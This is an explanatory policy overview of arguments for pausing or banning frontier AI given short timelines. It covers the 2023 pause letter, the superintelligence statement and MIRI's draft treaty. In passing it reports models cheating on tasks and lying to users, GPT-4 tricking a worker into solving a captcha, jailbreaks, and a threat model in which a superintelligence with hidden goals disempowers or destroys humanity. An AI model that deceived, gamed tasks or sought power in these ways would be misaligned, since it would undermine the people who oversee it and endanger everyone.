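# Short AI timelines as a reason to pause AI, and the reply that it is too late

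## What short timelines are and what a pause would stop

Short AI timelines are forecasts that AI able to do most human intellectual work, or to automate AI research, will arrive within a few years. Since 2023, open letters, protest groups, legislators and employees of AI companies have cited such forecasts as a reason to pause, ban or slow work on the most capable general models (frontier AI). Many of their opponents share these forecasts but reply that if such AI is so near, nobody can enforce a pause in time, or a pause would give rivals the lead, or it would come too late to help.

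AI development consists of several activities, and a company can halt one while continuing the others. Both sides often speak of stopping AI development as if it were a single activity.

### How a frontier model is made

A company's researchers first test new designs, data and training methods in runs much smaller than the final one, and these experiments take up a large share of the company's chips. The company then pretrains the model for weeks or months on many thousands of chips, teaching it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives the model broad knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant. In later training, the company shows it examples of good answers, then rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as coding and mathematics. Staff then use the model inside the company, including for research on its successor, before the company releases it to customers.

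A pause could act on any of these steps. The best-known call for one, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It added that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Experiments, internal use and sales could continue.

Later proposals often limit training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Outsiders may be able to check this number, but it is only an indirect measure of capability. Better methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of calculations, so the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides for lowering its thresholds over time. A government could instead cap the computing power that companies use for experiments, or make them wait before using a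 new model for research. It could also block a model's release, but the company could still use the model internally unless that was restricted too.

Once AI does much of the research, the length of the delay depends heavily on which step is restricted. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause, ran several limits through the group's model of AI progress (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). In the model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Barring each new model from helping with AI research for its first 14 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if a company followed the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates come from a single model and have wide uncertainty, and Lifland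 thinks the pretraining figure is somewhat too low. The gap between the two limits is still plausible, because if experiments continue during a pretraining delay, the next run starts late but with better methods.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, so progress may speed itself up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for models that build their successors with no human involvement, and puts current practice somewhere short of that.

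None of these is easy to measure, so forecasters lean on something that is. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model it tests. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each agent it fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human expert time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research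 have since kept improving rapidly and have become harder to measure.

People often mistake the time horizon for how long an AI can work on its own. It measures tasks by how long they take humans, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear success criteria, and the human times are those of someone new to the project. Even within the task set, the horizon is an average that hides uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the measure's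 main creators warned that many people overstate its precision.

It is also unclear how to get from a time horizon to a date for AGI. An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes AGI as having an infinite horizon, since it could complete tasks of any length that expert humans can. But a quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite. To get a date, a forecaster must either choose some finite horizon as good enough or assume that the doublings get faster. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had the same problem with a more modest milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They could not tell which horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite horizon does.

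The group's next, more demanding milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that this will likely arrive in 2027. The milestones after that are AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work, and then superintelligence. A forecaster who is confident about one milestone may still be doubtful about the next.

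METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) called this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. Acceleration depends on a loop in which more capable models supply more research labor, the labor produces more useful research, and the research yields more capable models. If labor multiplies but the supply of chips for experiments does not, the loop may stall at the second step. Davidson thinks either outcome is possible. He adds that even without runaway acceleration, automation would make progress two to three times faster, and that the world cannot handle that either. The case for a pause therefore need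 not depend on runaway acceleration.

The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If a pause succeeded and the predicted events did not happen in 2027, that would not show the forecast had been wrong.

### Four different demands

People who want AI to stop or slow down call for quite different measures, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

| Demand | What stops | For how long | What ends it |
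|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | Training of models above a stated level | A set period, such as six months | The calendar |
| Conditional moratorium | Training of models above a stated level | Open | Evidence that developers can build them safely, or another stated condition |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Any work to build superintelligence; other AI continues | Open | Scientific consensus on safety, and public consent |
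| Pacing | Nothing outright; companies must take longer over some steps | As long as the rules last | A change in the rules |

The 2023 letter is the standard example of a fixed-term pause, although its signatories asked for "at least" six months and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The protest group PauseAI proposes a conditional moratorium, which would stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024).

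A condition can also decide when a pause begins. Under the treaty described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, work would continue until AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, judged the risks unacceptable. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out a version for companies, in which developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume once they meet safety thresholds. Proposals of this kind do not need a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive, because if it is far off, the pause does not begin yet.

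The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition rather than a pause, and its target is superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It welcomes "innovative AI tools". But companies approach superintelligence by improving ordinary models, so a working ban would have to limit AI at some level below superintelligence.

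Pacing limits how fast AI improves but does not stop it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, states explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he compares pacing to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

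### The argument for a pause and the replies to it

Advocates put the case in many ways, but most versions need these premises:

1. AI able to do most intellectual work, or to automate AI research, is near.
2. Methods for making it safe, and institutions for overseeing it, will not be ready by then.
3. A pause is feasible: someone can start it in time and make it hold for everyone who matters.
4. People would use the time gained well.

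Therefore companies or governments should pause. (Strictly, the conclusion also needs the judgment that the harm avoided outweighs the benefits delayed, such as new medicines.)

The reply that a pause is unenforceable is an objection to premise 3. If outsiders cannot check who is training what, only honest developers would pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, grants part of this. It says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately, and concludes that the US government should help develop them. Others cite the same lack of tools as a reason to give up on a pause.

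The reply that a pause helps rivals is also an objection to premise 3, specifically to the words "for everyone who matters". It is strongest against a company or country pausing alone. PauseAI accepts the objection in that case, which is why the group wants a global pause. The objection also bears on premise 4, because if one country pauses alone, whoever continues gets the benefit of the time.

The reply that it is "too late" has two versions, which people often confuse. In the first, too little time remains to set up enforcement before dangerous AI arrives, which is again an objection to premise 3. In the second, the decisive moment has already passed, for instance because the necessary chips and methods are already widespread. If so, even a pause that everyone obeyed would gain nothing, and premise 4 fails. The opposite objection is that a pause would come "too early". Amodei thinks a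 pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

All of these replies are consistent with premise 1, and the first version of "too late" depends on it, so the claim that AI is near doesn't by itself support either side. Let T be the number of years until dangerous AI arrives if nobody pauses, S the years until safety methods and institutions are ready, and E the years it takes to set up an enforceable pause. A pause is needed only if T is less than S, and it can start in time only if E is less than T. Suppose, for illustration, that S is six years and E is three. If dangerous AI is ten years away, no pause is needed. If it is four years away, a pause is both needed and possible, and it has to last at least two years. If it is two years away, the need is greater, but a pause can't start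 in time.

So shortening the timeline creates a case for a pause, but shortening it past a certain point removes that case. That point depends on S and E, and estimates differ widely. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, and therefore wants an international agreement. Neither S nor E is fixed. Governments can shorten E by preparing before they decide whether to pause, but S may hardly shrink during a pause if safety researchers need stronger models to study.

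### The main calls, March 2023 to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a pause of at least six months.
- 29 March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues in TIME that the letter asks for too little.
- November 2023: A draft treaty proposes a global cap on training compute and a ban on human-level AI.
- 9 October 2024: PauseAI issues a version of its proposal for a global pause until safe, democratically controlled AI is possible.
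- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launches its statement for a prohibition of superintelligence.
- March 2026: Unions, religious groups and campaigners back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), for keeping humans in charge of AI.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask for the means to pace automated AI research.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for an immediate slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reports.
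- September 2026: Alex Sobel in the British Parliament, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the US Congress, introduce bills to ban superintelligence.
- 22 September 2026: UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for "responsible pacing" of AI.
- 24 September 2026: Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, urges every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement.
- 18 November 2026: Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, pleads with everyone building frontier AI to stop.
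- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposes legislation with speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and again rejects a pause.

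## The 2023 open letter and the six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts, and the remaining signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The letter is two pages long, and much of the later argument was about questions it left open.

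### What the signatories asked for

The signatories addressed "all AI labs" and wanted the pause to include "all key actors", but named none. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it meant the very small group able to train models beyond GPT-4.

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the first day that the letter did not define what would make a system "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute replied in its FAQ that most researchers regard training compute as a good proxy, so a pause could cover every run above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so other companies could not have determined on their own whether a planned run would exceed it.

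The open letter called for the six-month pause to be "public and verifiable". It did not propose how outsiders could check that a company or country was keeping to the pause.

During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers and policymakers would also speed up government measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The signatories did not specify which governments should impose the fallback moratorium, under what law, or what would end it.

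The length of the pause did not match its purpose. The signatories also wrote that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and six months could easily pass without anyone meeting that condition. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and wrote that a pause could help to channel the political will for it. The six months were meant to start a process, and nobody had estimated how long it would take.

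### How far the case relied on nearness

The letter gives no date for AGI. It suggests that AGI is near by responding to OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories replied, "That point is now." As evidence, they said that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

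"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilization. Readers could already worry about propaganda and job losses from the AI of 2023. The other two dangers require much more capable systems, so they are a reason to stop at once only if such systems might be close.

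The institute said in the FAQ that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. It also told readers who thought AGI was hype that they had reason to worry, because AI was already causing harm. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-discovery model could design new biochemical weapons, and GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into solving a captcha, a test meant to keep bots out. These are reasons to regulate AI, but they are weaker reasons for the pause, because none of the systems involved was more powerful than GPT-4 and a pause on training would have left all of them in use.

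The signatories also made an argument that doesn't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They described large models as unpredictable, with abilities that emerge as the models grow. If developers can't tell in advance what a larger model will be able to do, each new training run carries some risk even if AGI is probably far away. The letter includes no estimate of how large that risk was in 2023.

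### Who signed, and what they expected

More than 1,100 people had signed when Kahn reported on the letter. The count had reached 27,565 by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810. The signatories included Bengio and Russell, the physicist John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Pranksters added some false names after the text leaked. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the prominent names at the top of the list.

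Most of the people who could have carried out the pause did not sign the letter. Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were not among the signatories. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

Few signatories expected a pause. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with signatories, found none who were strongly confident that a pause was realistic. Very few had signed because they thought the letter might cause one, and few agreed with all or even most of the text. The interviewees do not necessarily represent all 31,810 signatories, but others expressed similar doubts publicly. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed on the first day, told Murray that he doubted a real pause could be implemented. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone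 would actually agree" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

### Catching up, and the Asilomar precedent

One worry was that other countries would use the pause to catch up. The Future of Life Institute answered in its FAQ that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. It did not estimate how far behind they were. The argument about timing would no longer have applied if governments had extended the pause until the safety work was finished, which the institute itself expected to take longer than six months.

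As a precedent, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together DNA from different organisms. By its account, researchers had halted such experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for the rest, and biotechnology then made huge progress.

Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily and start again under rules. But the scientists who stopped were doing the experiments themselves, mostly in universities that depended on public grants, so a funding agency could later require grant recipients to follow the rules. In 2023 most signatories of the open letter did not work at the companies they wanted to pause, and those companies were competing for customers and investment.

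Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected to these comparisons in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons or human clones, that the know-how was already widespread, and that a GPT-3-class model could run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against trying to contain existing AI, but a weaker one against a short pause at the frontier, because only a handful of companies could train anything beyond GPT-4 at the time.

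### The critics of 2023 and the replies to them

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. The forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces long extracts from his TIME article. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. He argued that people could not learn safety from their failures, as they do in other fields, because the first failure would kill everyone.

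He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would cap training compute, lower the cap as methods improved, and track every AI chip sold. He argued that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. His case depends less on short timelines than it may seem, because if solving safety takes thirty years, six months is too little whether dangerous AI is five years away or twenty.

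Readers of the forum post disagreed about the airstrikes. One, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20%, called it insane to risk nuclear war with China on those odds. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither strike led to war. A third answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. That seems right, so force could at most hold smaller countries to a treaty the major powers had already joined.

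The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, came closest to replying when it said the pause could channel political will for slower work. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, did sign the letter, so someone could share much of Yudkowsky's outlook and still support it as a first step.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different complaint at an MIT event in April. He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). An earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, but Altman said it was not and would not be "for some time". He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*.

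The institute had already answered part of this by proposing a compute threshold. But such a threshold would not have covered the work Altman described, since developers can make an existing model more useful, and more dangerous, without a larger training run. And if OpenAI, the leading company, was not training GPT-5, it could have observed much of the pause with little disruption to its work.

Altman also told the audience that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release, Business Insider reported. This delayed the model's release, whereas the signatories wanted to stop training. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later defended the focus on training by comparing it to restrictions on virus research. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that governments restrict work on dangerous viruses inside the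 laboratory because the dangerous thing already exists by the time there is a product to test.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought a pause would do harm. He argued on Twitter that AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that having them halt technologies they do not understand would set a terrible precedent. The letter's signatories had already addressed the benefits by exempting existing systems and calling for a long "AI summer" of putting them to use. They agreed with Ng that governments might have to step in to enforce a pause, but disagreed with him about whether governments should.

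Researchers who study the harms of current AI were angrier, partly because the letter cited some of them. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the first paper in its references, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, had argued that existing AI could already worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human level.

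Narayanan and Kapoor set out the fullest version of this criticism. For each danger in the letter they named one that was already hurting people:

- The signatories feared floods of AI propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, and worried more about people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted by an automated tool.
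- The signatories feared the automation of all jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to artists whose work companies had used without pay, and to workers who filtered toxic content from ChatGPT's data for less than two dollars an hour.
- The signatories feared losing control of civilization. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential details, and expected worse once companies connected them to personal data.

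They also thought that exaggerating what AI could do, even as a warning, was free advertising for its makers.

Tegmark told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserve attention, and that citing a paper means only that it supports the sentence in which it is cited. The institute added in its FAQ that it had backed rules against present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. These replies address the charge of indifference to present harms, but not the more practical objection that halting new training does nothing about models already on the market. The critics were right about that. Their charge of hype looks weaker now, given how quickly AI has since improved on long professional tasks.

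### What followed

No company paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, before the letter's date, and had reportedly bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*. This looks like bad faith, and some people accused him of trying to slow down OpenAI. Tegmark replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, though the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Musk may also have sincerely wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone.

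Six months later, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI companies should slow down, and by that standard he was "overwhelmed" by the letter's success, citing Senate hearings and polls. He had also become more worried about timing. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of that, he said, and company leaders had gone from talking of decades to talking of one or two years. He stressed that he did not know the date himself.

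His account of the aim fits what other signatories told interviewers in 2023. It fits less well with the FAQ, where the institute called a pause by the racing companies its "central hope". The letter drew attention to AI risk, but politicians might well have taken up the subject without it, since GPT-4 had just come out and ChatGPT was a few months old.

### The May 2023 Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, who had not signed the March letter, signed this statement. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

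The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it aims to open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Its single sentence contains no forecast, no request to any company and no mention of a pause. Tegmark later gave a similar aim for the March letter, but that aim was easier to achieve with a text that committed nobody to anything.

Some commentators suspected that the company leaders wanted good publicity or friendly regulation. But a person could believe in the danger and still reject the pause, as Geoffrey Hinton did. Hinton, who had left Google that year to warn about AI, signed the May statement but thought the March proposal made no sense, because the research would happen in China if not in the United States.

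### A promise that nobody could check

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem", as Mollman reports. The institute similarly believed that the companies would themselves like a pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

A small calculation shows when that could work. Let p be a company's estimate of the chance that its rivals will really stop, and L what it loses by pausing while they continue. Let G be how much better off it is if it keeps to a pause that the others also keep than if it cheats on them. It should then pause if

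pG > (1 − p)L

If L is three times G, the company must be more than 75% sure that its rivals will stop. A bare promise may not make it that sure, but inspections might. If the company would do better by cheating even when everyone else has stopped, G is negative, and someone has to impose penalties because no amount of trust is enough. The institute's hope therefore depended on G being positive and on companies believing public promises without inspection. Neither condition was tested in 2023, since no leading company made the promise.

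A promise to pause would have been hard to believe. In April 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. From outside, this looked the same as observing the pause, but if OpenAI had started a training run the following week, its rivals would have had no agreed way to find out.

By September the Future of Life Institute was asking for regulation instead. Its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended that governments require registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits of powerful systems and licenses to deploy them. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that the "steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

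## Prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to be confident of safety before building powerful AI, but they asked for a pause of only six months. Supporters of a prohibition keep the safety condition and drop the six-month limit. Suppose again that dangerous AI is T years away and that safety methods and institutions will be ready in S years. A fixed pause of d years delays the danger from T to T + d, which is long enough only if T + d is at least S. Nobody knows S, so nobody can be confident that a given d is long enough. A ban that lasts until people know how to control superintelligence does not require choosing d in advance, because it ends at S.

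Such a ban also has to begin early. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training no longer removes the danger, because anyone with a copy can run it. If the model is beyond human control, nobody can correct the mistake. Supporters of the ban therefore don't think it can wait until superintelligence is visibly close, and those who expect superintelligence within a few years want the ban now.

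The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe is strong if nobody can yet control it and nobody is about to learn how. But showing that it is safe could take decades, and until then the ban would hold back whatever good such systems might do. Legislators would also have to define superintelligence, which nobody has built, precisely enough to make building it a crime punishable by prison.

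### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The only reference to timing is in a short preamble, which mentions that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds that leading experts expect it in less than ten years. This forecast is much less specific than the 2027 dates some forecasters now give, but it is enough for the argument if making superintelligence safe would take longer than that decade.

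The two conditions reverse the usual burden of proof. Normally a company may train a model unless someone shows it is dangerous, but under the statement nobody may build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The institute did not specify which scientists count, how many dissenters a "broad" consensus can tolerate, or how anyone would measure public buy-in. A minority could therefore keep the ban in place forever under a strict reading, while a government could claim to have met the conditions under a loose one by appointing a friendly panel.

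The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to mean that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk is very low, though not necessarily zero. All three readings have the same practical effect as long as no company can show that its system would be safe, but they would have different effects once a company claimed that it could.

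The unusually mixed list of signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the count later reached 71,390, more than twice as many as signed the 2023 letter. That total includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. With support this broad, a legislator of either party can now back a ban without looking eccentric. The list is weak evidence about the risk itself, since most signatories have no special knowledge of it.

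The institute published a US poll at the same time. In it, 64% of respondents thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result, because someone who rejects unregulated development may want licensing or liability rules and have no objection to superintelligence. The relevant figure is the 64%, a clear majority, though a campaigning organization released the poll to support its own proposal.

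### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

The statement's preamble lists possible harms, from lost jobs to extinction, without arguing that any of them is likely. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

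*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the book and summarizes its reasoning. Developers train an AI model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers, or more, until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can read a model's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training, so a high score doesn't show which one the model has.

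A more capable model might understand what its makers want and still not share that goal, just as people know that evolution favored those who left descendants and use contraception anyway. A superintelligence with its own goals would have a reason to stop humans from building a rival. It might also destroy humans as a side effect of pursuing something else. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that developers couldn't fix this by trial and error.

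The early steps of the argument are well supported. Users still trick the leading models into giving answers that their developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. The conclusion that extinction is nearly certain has much weaker support. The same models do what people ask most of the time, and even if nobody can verify a model's goals, it doesn't follow that those goals will be lethal.

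Scher and colleagues don't need the jump, because they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be far beyond what governments accept elsewhere, such as in the nuclear industry. This argument is stronger, though expert opinion is more divided than their wording suggests. In the 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task, and most put it lower. The argument also works only if a ban would reduce the risk, which depends on the ban's terms.

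### What MIRI's draft agreement would require

The draft is the most detailed plan for a prohibition. Its limits depend on training compute:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, there are no restrictions on the size of a run.

People could keep using existing models, but the upper limit is too low to allow training many of them again. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone could already download both. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and setting the limit too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low.

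Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only a week to perform 10^22. The chip limit is therefore most effective against the largest computations, where the danger is greatest.

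A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start, and after a little over four years, what would have taken about a hundred times as much. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to monitor. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the skills to do such research. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

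This is the least attractive part of the plan, as its drafters admit, but I can't be dropped without giving up the rest.

 If governments capped compute and left research free, better methods would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and nobody could monitor all of those.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and recruit as many other countries as possible by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A country or group caught working toward superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means, which could include sabotage or force.

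The restrictions might last for decades. The drafters suggest lifting them once alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend) has had years of success, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are more specific than those in the 2025 statement. The drafters concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

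Some AI companies hope that early human-level AI will do the alignment research, so that a brief pause is enough. Scher and colleagues reply that such systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. That is a good reason not to rely on this approach, but it doesn't show that the approach will fail. Anyone who thinks it will probably work has much less reason to accept decades of restrictions on research.

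The drafters thought in November 2025 that their plan was technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that delay would weaken it. They wanted to halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Independent forecasts at the time put this between 2028 and 2033. Some forecasters now expect it in 2027, so governments may need these more intrusive controls sooner than the drafters hoped.

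### ControlAI and the wait for a warning

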